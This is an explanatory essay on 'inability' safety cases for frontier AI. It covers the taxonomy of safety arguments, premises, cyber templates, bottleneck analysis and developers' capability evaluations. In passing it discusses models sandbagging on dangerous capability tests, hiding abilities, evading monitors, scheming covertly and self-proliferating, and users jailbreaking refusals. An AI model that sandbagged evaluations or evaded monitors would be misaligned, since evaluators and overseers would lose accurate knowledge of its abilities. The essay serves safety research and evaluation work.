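# Inability arguments that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

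## What an inability argument is and where it is used

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe with respect to a particular harm because it cannot cause or enable that harm, even without safeguards. For example, a developer who makes this argument about biological weapons claims that a determined person with unrestricted access to the model would get no meaningful help from it in making one. The argument depends only on the model's abilities, not on whether it is honest, obedient or well supervised.

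Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time) have relied on inability arguments for years, often without writing them down. A company makes an inability argument when it tests a new model for dangerous abilities, finds nothing it considers serious and releases the model on that basis, even if it doesn't use the term.

### Safety cases, thresholds and tests

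The written form of such an argument, called a safety case, comes from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. It has four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which these apply. In the paper's illustrative sketch for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and the central argument is an inability argument. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

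Safety cases emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety had traditionally meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make developers think through the safety of the whole system. Nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles now use safety cases. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Some critics say they give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. That worry also applies to AI, since a neat diagram of claims looks much the same whether the tests behind it are good or bad.

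AI developers have still adopted the idea. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces its rise in the safety policies of leading companies and in international research agendas. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

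Nobody can directly test the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe, so developers break it into threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by what route and to what target. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure about as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next skill tier up. They recommend starting with the threat models that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be able to help with harder ones.

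A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says extra protection is needed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google examines the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. The levels describe what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", so they don't take safeguards into account. A framework of this kind applies to all of a company's models. If the safety case for one system relies on the framework, it also has to explain why staying below the thresholds is safe enough.

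Developers run dangerous capability evaluations to test whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) piloted a set of these evaluations on the company's Gemini models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation (roughly, a model spreading and sustaining copies of itself), self-reasoning and self-modification, and biological and nuclear risk.

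An inability argument does not rely on safeguards, the measures that keep a capable model from doing harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a closed-off computing environment), blocking and monitoring. Google also counts security around the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy.

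### The infant, the prisoner and the honest robber

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual classification of safety arguments and the name "inability". It illustrates the classification with arguments that a diamond is safe from a robber. The argument is one of inability if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. It is one of control if he is an adult who could steal the diamond if he were not in jail. It is one of trustworthiness if he is at large but does not steal. People rely on deference if the head of the security service says that the diamond is secure and they have good reason to believe her.

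In the analogy, the robber is the AI system and the theft is the catastrophe. Control means measures such as monitoring and isolation. Trustworthiness means the system consistently behaves as intended even though it could do great damage. Deference means asking other AI systems whether this one is safe, provided their judgement is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four roughly in that order as AI becomes more powerful.

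Inability and control arguments both claim that a model can't cause harm, but an inability argument has to hold with every restriction removed. Clymer and colleagues ask whether the system would still be harmless on an unmonitored server with substantial computing power, or after its developer had released it for anyone to download and alter. They divide the argument into six premises, one of which is that the model still fails at harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks after testers have trained it specifically to succeed at them.

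This standard is demanding, but an inability argument that meets it still holds if someone steals the model's weights. A control argument depends on the weights staying secure, because a thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring. An inability argument also holds if a user gets around the model's refusals, because the model lacks the dangerous capabilities the user would be seeking.

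Comparing a model to an infant is slightly misleading, because infants become more capable on their own, while a model's weights normally stay the same after release unless someone changes them. But a model's capabilities can still grow through the tools, prompts and further training that users add. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the inability to last for the whole deployment, not just when the model is tested.

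### Cannot, cannot for now, and has not yet

Suppose people worry that a model could help an amateur break into a company's network. The developer might say that the model cannot give that help, that it cannot do so under present safeguards, or that nobody has seen it do so. These are different claims, though they can look interchangeable in a press release.

These three claims are easiest to tell apart by what would make each one false. "The model cannot do it" is false if anyone can get the help from the model using tools and retraining realistically available to them. "It cannot do it under present safeguards" is false if a user finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the model's refusals), the monitoring misses something, or the weights leak. "Nobody has seen it do it" describes only past trials, so it supports very little on its own. It would still be true of those trials even if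 the model succeeded tomorrow.

Even specialists can confuse inability with trustworthiness. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category of "intrinsic" arguments, and its example begins with the claim that a system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The evidence it offers is that safety training makes the system refuse to produce disallowed instructions across the tested scenarios. This does not support the claim, because further training can remove the refusals, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done what the user asked. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the refusals would be evidence of trustworthiness, not of inability.

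The gap between "cannot" and "has not yet" is harder to close, because every inability argument starts from failed attempts. Phuong and colleagues carefully wrote that they "do not find evidence of strong dangerous capabilities". Concluding that the models lack such capabilities requires the further premise that the tests would have brought them out had they been there. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can show a model has a dangerous ability just by demonstrating it, but that showing the model lacks the ability is much harder, because better prompting sometimes raises performance a great deal and a more advanced model might hide what it can do.

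Company policy has to move from test results to a judgment about risk at some point, and Google's framework does so explicitly. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the thresholds, Google deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms. This is an inability argument, and it depends on whether the assessment can reliably show that a model is below the thresholds.

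### A model acting alone and a model helping a person

Anyone claiming inability also has to specify whether they mean the inability of people using an AI system or of the system acting on its own. Clymer and colleagues give examples of both. In one, terrorists ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. In another, an AI system survives and copies itself across the internet, earning money until it has substantial resources.

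When a person is involved, the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at the task with the model than without it. The person supplies motive, physical labor and equipment, and can often make up for the model's mistakes. A model that can't finish any dangerous task by itself might therefore still make a dangerous person more likely to succeed. In 2025, Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would give uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it switched on stronger protections as a precaution. Testing the model alone would not have settled the doubt, which was about what those people could do with it.

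A model acting alone is less able to cause harm because it has to manage every step, including those where somebody tries to stop it. Tests of a model's ability to act alone are also harder to trust, because a model with aims of its own might have a reason to fail them. Developers tend to assess the two kinds of harm separately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one part on misuse, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and another on loss of control. The two kinds can overlap, since an AI system could work with human accomplices, as Clymer and colleagues note, but an argument that covers only one does not rule out the other.

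### Why developers began here

Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because they consider it "the simplest and best understood argument" that a system will not do a particular harmful thing. They observed in 2024 that developers largely relied on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short account of the same work, describes it as the implicit argument whenever someone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

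Much of the appeal of an inability argument is that the developer has less to prove than when arguing from trustworthiness or control. To argue from trustworthiness, a developer has to predict how a model will behave in situations unlike the tests and on rare inputs that no tester tried. For advanced systems, it may also have to show that the model is not merely behaving well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, which, according to Clymer and colleagues, will probably take fundamental research. To argue from control, it has to show that neither users nor the model can get round the safeguards. If the model is too weak to do the harm, the developer doesn't need to understand its aims or estimate how strong the safeguards are. However, the aims matter again once a model is capable enough to underperform on purpose, because the test results then depend on whether it was trying.

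Clymer and colleagues rated arguments of each kind on three scales. For inability, they rated the argument from dangerous capability evaluations. They rated its practicality "strong", meaning that a frontier company could use it within about a year without fundamental research advances. Their detailed discussion lowers this to "moderate - strong", because researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) reliably brings out a hidden ability. They also rated its maximum strength "strong", meaning that at its best it could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level without any other argument. They give GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a model for which this works. Even there they want a large margin of safety, because it is difficult to rule out that later tools would make a released model more dangerous.

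They rated the inability argument "weak" on scalability, meaning how capable a system the argument can still cover. To score even "moderate", an argument has to work for AI that can automate at least half of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. Such a system would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as the ability to run a profitable operation online and copy itself. This seems right. The skills that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist overlap heavily with the ones an inability argument has to show it lacks, so a developer that makes its models more commercially useful also makes its own argument more likely to be false.

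The AI Security Institute warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach a threshold, because small doubts about the tests, the threshold and whether the model is holding back start to matter. Developers that turn to other arguments still need to make some inability claims. A developer that relies on monitoring has to show that the model cannot evade the monitor, and one that relies on safeguards against misuse has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm intentionally.

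By late 2026 the inability argument was still in use for some harms but no longer for others. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after its Astra model came close to a critical cyber threshold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a safety-case review, found "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and relying mainly on control. Yet in October Google still claimed limited ability for Gemini 4 Argon, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

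## Writing out the claim and every assumption it needs

The claim "the model is not dangerous" is too vague for any test result to contradict. A developer can make it testable by naming the model version, its users, the access they will have, the period covered and the harm in question.

The model version is easy to overlook. When the UK AI Security Institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on the computers that run industrial equipment, the model could not complete it, digit.fyi reported. In a later evaluation, Claude Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Evaluation*. The claim "Claude Mythos cannot complete Cooling Tower", with no version or date, would have been well supported after the first evaluation but false by the later one.

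Goemans and colleagues sort users into seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a state that can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. The technical non-expert in their worked example is in the second tier, and might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The cybersecurity apprentice, one tier up, has the same budget and one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues also assume that users have access to typical fine-tuning, some computing budget and a scaffold (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). Clymer and colleagues define the period the claim covers as a "deployment window", which a developer can extend only after a reassessment.

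The full claim might read, "Version 2.1 of this model will not enable a technical non-expert to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. This holds until 30 June 2027, even with every safeguard removed, for a non-expert who has $1,000, several weeks, and access to ordinary tools and fine-tuning."

This wording is clumsy, but it shows what the claim leaves out. Uplift here means rising a whole tier, so the claim would still be true if the model let the data analyst attack a hundred targets instead of one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover larger or more frequent attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a general method for assessing safety cases to this template. Its checklist of errors includes using "uplift" in a stricter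 sense near the top of an argument than lower down.

### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments a standard structure with six premises:

1. A red team (people playing the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or the model could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, such that a model that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
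3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has to do the proxy tasks.
5. The model will keep failing them throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the model at finding harmful strategies.

Only the third premise is a test result. The fourth could be false if the model can do a task using a method the training examples don't show, or if the examples are too few or too alike. The sixth requires the list of strategies to be good enough, whereas any list satisfies the first. Clymer and colleagues expect the sixth to be hard to justify, since a red team will not think of everything and will probably not find the best scaffold. They suggest arguing that improvements in scaffolds will be too small to matter, or tracking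 those improvements and reassessing. Tracking helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

### The cyber template, level by level

Goemans and colleagues write out this kind of argument for cyberattacks. The two main kinds of step they use are decomposition, which breaks a claim into parts, and substitution, which replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. Each step needs a side-claim stating that the step is legitimate.

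The top-level objective is that the whole system poses acceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues word it qualitatively because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI. They divide the objective into domains such as cyber, weapons and loss of control, each with its own safety case. This division relies on a side-claim that the list includes every major domain and that the separate risks, each acceptable, add up to an acceptable total. The claim about the total could easily be false if several of the risks are only just tolerable.

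They then divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques, and novel ones, which evaluators cannot test for because nobody knows what they would look like. For novel attacks they rely on monitoring and on procedures for revising the safety case and taking the model offline in an emergency. Feakins objects that they give evidence for the claim of no risk from novel attacks but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. A bigger problem is that switching a model off is a control measure, so this part of the argument does not show inability. Switching off also fails for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), because the developer cannot recall the copies.

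Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to the template. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim could be false despite its evidence. The two that apply here are that harm could occur faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

The developer breaks conventional attacks down into threat models and has to justify the selection. The selection could be incomplete because governments may keep some attack methods secret.

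In the next step, evaluators use the model's scores on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges as a proxy for whether it could help a non-expert attack real infrastructure. In these challenges, the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. One set covers discovering weaknesses and the other covers exploiting them. The side-claim is that the tasks and pass marks are adequate. To set the pass marks, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The defeaters are that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, and that combined scores might miss some real-world ability.

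Evaluators then choose whether to run the tests automatically, have a person give the model hints during the tests, or run an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. One setup is rarely enough, because a skilled attacker could achieve more by building an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) than by chatting with the model.

The result comes below that. In the template's example, the model "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". This wording is slightly too weak, because the threat model is about a non-expert performing as well as an apprentice, and a model that exactly matched the apprentice would still satisfy the claim. The claim should be that the model scored lower than the baseline by a stated amount.

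The last level concerns whether the evaluators got the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues write that evaluators can miss it through "prosaic" underelicitation, where they do too little, or through sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose. Evidence that they got it includes records of the elicitation work, independent review of those records and the results of fine-tuning.

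### Side-claims with no evidence

The template assumes three side-claims without evidence. The first is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack. Goemans and colleagues treat this as true by logic because the two are opposites, but their definitions don't quite make them opposites. They define conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but attackers have not yet used is neither. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would fix the logic, but it would put such techniques in the branch that nobody tests.

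The second assumption is that nothing about the proxies matters except the choice of tasks and the pass marks. This would be false if, for example, a time limit far shorter than the attacker's several weeks made a capable model fail well-chosen tasks.

The third assumption is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only key sources of underelicitation. The template measures effort against what an attacker could "reasonably foreseeably" do to improve the model. If a user later found a way to elicit the capability that nobody could have foreseen, the inability claim would be false even though the evaluators had made enough effort and the model had not sandbagged.

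Writing down these assumptions and defeaters does not settle them. In the method that Barrett and colleagues use, an unresolved defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported. They also used a panel of 50 "experts", all instances of the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold up. The panel put seven of the eight between 62% and 73%. The estimates varied little between runs, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence.

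### Whether the easiest threat models are enough

Starting with the least demanding threat models, which Goemans and colleagues call the "easiest", saves developers a great deal of work, but this works only if what is easy for people is also easy for models.

The tasks that are difficult for people are often not the ones that are difficult for AI models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared human teams with AI agents on the same challenges. On one logic challenge, 44% of the human teams succeeded, compared with about 92% of the agents. Agents were strongest on problems they could solve by writing and running code, such as those in cryptography, and did worse than people at reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works). *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) found a similar mismatch in routine system administration. Capable models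 almost always completed one task that the researchers had labelled hard, while some weaker models mostly failed comparison tasks labelled easy.

A model could therefore fail the easy route but succeed at a harder one that consists mainly of programming. A test can also miss an ability if the model gets stuck before the stage that requires it. In the first Cooling Tower test, Claude Mythos got stuck on the ordinary IT systems, so its failure showed little about how it would have handled the industrial equipment behind them. An expert attacker could get past the IT systems unaided and use the model on the industrial equipment. Testing only the novice's route would miss that a model useless to a novice might be useful to that expert.

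The rule still works when a model is weak in all areas. When a model is closer to a threshold, the developer should choose the routes that are easiest for it, and include at least one in which a skilled person does the parts the model is bad at.

### How confident six premises can make anyone

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six premises. If the premises are independent, meaning that whether one holds is no guide to whether the others do, the chance that all six hold is

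$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735$$

or about 74%. If the reviewer doesn't know how the premises are related, there is still a guaranteed floor. Each has a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of these, which is 30%. So the chance that all six hold is at least 70%. It is exactly 70% if no two premises can be false together, and it rises to 95% if they are always false together. Barrett and colleagues did similar sums for a seven-part fragment of an expanded version of the template. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each part.

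So an argument can be unreliable even when each premise looks plausible. But the 26% is the chance that the argument contains a false premise, not the chance that the model is dangerous, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is faulty. If the model would be harmless in nine out of ten cases where a premise is false, the chance that it is harmless overall is about 97%.

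Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Even if there were no risk when all six premises hold, a 26% chance that the argument is faulty would meet that limit only if fewer than about 0.4% of the faulty cases ended in catastrophe.

The 95% figures are also invented. After careful testing, the third premise might be nearly certain while the sixth is little better than a guess. Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough argument tends to get a lower score because it writes out more steps. They cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. The calculation is probably more useful for finding the weakest premise than for deciding whether to release a model.

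Dependence between claims can matter more when an argument needs only one of them to be true. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument was that the model would need both stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that it lacked at least one of them. If a reviewer is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks this awareness, and the two judgements are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 99%. If one flaw in the testing would undermine both judgements, the chance could be as low as 90%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises this possibility as a reason to doubt an inability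 argument of this type, because both claims depend on the same method of proxy evaluation.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing of the current kind will not solve the basic problem. An inability argument needs an upper bound on a model's ability, and completed tasks establish only a lower bound. Failed tasks don't supply the upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they elicited the model's best performance.

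Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt each and 100% when allowed several attempts. An inability claim based on the first result would have been badly wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

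Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse of existing models. There, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers can, rather than find its true limit. They might do this, for instance, by fine-tuning a version without safety training while the public has only monitored access. But this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so an inability argument that depends on it is not robust to theft.

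Their general point seems right for models near a threshold but too strong for models far below one. For example, we are confident that GPT-2 could not carry out a serious cyberattack partly because it does so badly at much easier things.

Goemans and colleagues do not claim that their template guarantees safety, and they accept that some of its claims could be false. They argue that even an imperfect explicit argument makes decisions more rigorous and shows people exactly where they disagree. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument praised it for giving them something concrete to inspect. Their praise shows that writing an argument out helps reviewers, but not that it leads to better decisions. Feakins warns of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer already planned to do.

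Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, agree with Goemans and colleagues that developers should write their assumptions down. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the defence. The two groups disagree about what should happen when an assumption has no good support. Goemans and colleagues want developers to record the gap and work on mitigations, and they expect the unfinished argument to be useful in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop, so under their rule the template's unsupported assumption that it lists every key source of underelicitation could be enough to halt work on a high-risk model.

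## Finding the abilities a harm cannot happen without

Failing a test is evidence of safety only if the harm requires the ability being tested. A model that cannot write a convincing phishing email could still help an attacker who does not use phishing. So a developer has to work out which abilities the harm requires before choosing tests. A bottleneck capability is an ability that a given route to harm requires, and bottleneck analysis is the search for such abilities.

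An analyst lists the routes by which someone could cause the harm, splits each into steps, and looks for steps that every route needs. Suppose the harm is shutting down a factory through its computers, and the analyst finds three routes:

- Route 1: find a software flaw → write an attack program → stay hidden → cause damage
- Route 2: trick an employee → stay hidden → cause damage
- Route 3: recruit an insider → cause damage

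An attacker has to complete every step of a route, so one missing ability is enough to block it. But the attacker needs only one route, so the developer has to show that every route is blocked. An attacker who cannot write the attack program can still use routes 2 and 3, and one who cannot stay hidden can still use route 3. Only "cause damage" appears in all three routes, so it is the only ability whose absence would prevent the harm by itself. The developer could also show that two abilities are missing, such as staying hidden and recruiting an insider, because every route requires at least one of them.

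However, an ability that the model lacks is a bottleneck only if the attacker cannot get it elsewhere, whether from a colleague, an ordinary tool, a purchase or another AI model. The model's inability to recruit an insider does not block route 3, because a person can do the recruiting. Bottlenecks therefore depend on who is attacking. The need to find an unknown software flaw might stop a data analyst with $1,000, but it would not stop a state that employs people to find such flaws.

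The analyst also has to check that no other route avoids the step, including routes not yet on the list. And evaluators must be able to measure the ability. Good judgement may be essential to a complicated attack, but it is of little use in an inability argument unless someone can build a test that a model with good judgement would pass.

A model can also be bad at a step without being unable to do it. If it succeeds one time in ten, attempts are independent, and failures don't set the attacker back, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

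### Measuring a bottleneck by its cost

Few steps in a cyberattack meet this standard, because someone with enough money can usually get past them. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, therefore define a bottleneck more loosely, as a stage that presents "significant hurdles" for the attacker. They argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is that it could make these stages cheap. For example, finding a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) can take an expert months, which has limited zero-day attacks to well-resourced groups.

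Their method has four stages. They first chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, using data on real incidents and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They compare this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. A developer could estimate the cost of the same attacks again as AI improves and see how far it has fallen.

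Next, they divided each attack into seven standard phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They used detailed timelines of past breaches and experts' estimates of relative cost to find the expensive phases. In the third stage, evaluators design tests for those phases. The tests can measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. Finally, evaluators run the tests and use the results to estimate how much the model lowers the cost of attacks.

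Rodriguez and colleagues tried this on an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at operational security (avoiding detection and identification) but only 6.25% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". They also observed that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and often overlooked evasion. An inability argument based only on those tests would have tested this model only in its weakest area.

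Rodriguez and colleagues designed the method to help defenders set priorities, so it needs some adjustment before it can support an inability argument. They chose attacks partly by how common they are. That makes sense for a defender with a limited budget, but a rare type of attack that they left out could still make an inability claim false. They also reported success rates, so anyone making an inability argument has to judge how much money or time a given rate would save an attacker.

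This example, with invented costs, shows why it matters which stage becomes cheaper. A criminal group has $150,000 to spend on an attack that costs $500,000 without AI.

| Stage | Without AI | AI cuts the cost of the attack program by 95% | AI makes every other stage free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Writing the attack program | $400,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
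| Getting in and staying hidden | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Causing damage | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Total | $500,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 |

A model that does three of the four stages for free leaves the attack far beyond the group's budget, while a model that helps with only the expensive stage brings it within reach. The three cheaper stages cost $100,000 together, so the group can afford the attack once the attack program costs $50,000 or less. The reduction this requires is

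$$\frac{500{,}000 - 150{,}000}{400{,}000} = 87.5\%$$

The developer can now test the claim that the model cuts the cost of writing the attack program by less than 87.5%. A group with only $90,000 could not afford the attack even if the program were free.

But the pass mark depends heavily on the cost estimates. If the three cheaper stages really cost $60,000 together, a 77.5% reduction would be enough to put the attack within reach, and a developer that had tested against 87.5% could wrongly conclude that it was still out of reach.

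### How Google used the method on Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies this approach to a much stronger model. Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, asked one or two experts per attack to estimate the cost of each phase, and then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. With so few experts per attack, errors as large as in the example above are quite possible.

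Google then identified four skills that the attacks require: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on the 12 hard challenges from its original set of 50, which cover individual bottleneck tasks. It made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. This result put Gemini 3 Pro above Google's alert threshold, an early warning that a model may be approaching a Critical Capability Level.

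Google nevertheless concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the level itself, citing preliminary results on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model completed none of them from start to finish.

The model could now do nearly all of the hard individual tasks, so the inability argument came to rely on the model being unable to complete a realistic attack with many stages. That would be a bottleneck for a model acting alone, but a weaker one for a model helping a person, because a skilled attacker can plan the operation and give the model one task at a time. Google's threshold concerns uplift to attackers, and Google expects AI to make sophisticated attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the four skills.

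The newer challenges are also harder and more realistic, so the model may have failed at individual stages and not just at joining them together. We cannot tell which from a count of completed attacks. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

### Whether laboratory skill is a bottleneck

In biology, the most disputed bottleneck is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and find hard to put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the examples of recognising subtle visual cues about a reaction's timing and knowing the unwritten parts of a procedure. If novices cannot succeed without this knowledge and a chatbot cannot give it to them, a model could know a great deal of biology without making them dangerous. Anthropic accepts that it would be less worried if this were true.

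Some recent evidence supports this view. Google describes model evaluations as "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where tacit knowledge is involved, so it has looked at early results from an outside laboratory trial. In its June 2026 system card (a safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that scientists using the model had produced chemical attack plans that were plausible on paper. The model "could not close" the remaining practical problems, including problems of scale, and its advice on scaling up was so general that only trained chemists could have carried it out. This is evidence that practical barriers still exist, although it comes from chemistry and from written plans, not laboratory work.

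In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier are flawed and may create a false sense of security. They include the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

Anthropic also has doubts about whether tacit knowledge is a barrier, because of a small laboratory pilot it ran in 2024. Some participants could use a version of Claude and others had only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without it. If people can do the work without AI, a lack of tacit knowledge is not what stops them.

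Both pieces of evidence are limited. The pilot had eight participants and used fairly basic procedures. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person could learn difficult chemistry, but not how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is different from growing a virus. But the developer has the heavier burden of proof, because calling tacit knowledge a bottleneck means claiming that the people in its threat model cannot get past it, and a few who did would refute that. Tacit knowledge probably does make novices more likely to fail, but the evidence is too weak for an inability argument to rely on tacit knowledge.

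Tacit knowledge may also consist of several abilities. A model cannot give someone steady hands, but it might well supply the unwritten parts of a procedure or explain why an experiment went wrong. Within a year, Claude went from below expert level to well above it on a virology troubleshooting test.

Barriers can also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic notes that cheaper supplies and standardised kits have made materials less of an obstacle, so a developer relying on such a barrier would have to recheck it even if its model had not changed.

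### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has written a bottleneck, scarce human expertise, into its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described the threat as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, making and using such weapons. The earlier threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" these groups, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise. Anthropic's update log (2026) dates the change to 26 May, though it attracted attention in August, when Anthropic released its next Risk Report.

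Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this expertise "the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do the whole job, from design to deployment, and would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

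Fixing the comparison at 2023 is useful because if Anthropic compared each new model with the latest rival models, every release could look like a small step even while AI as a whole was replacing the specialists.

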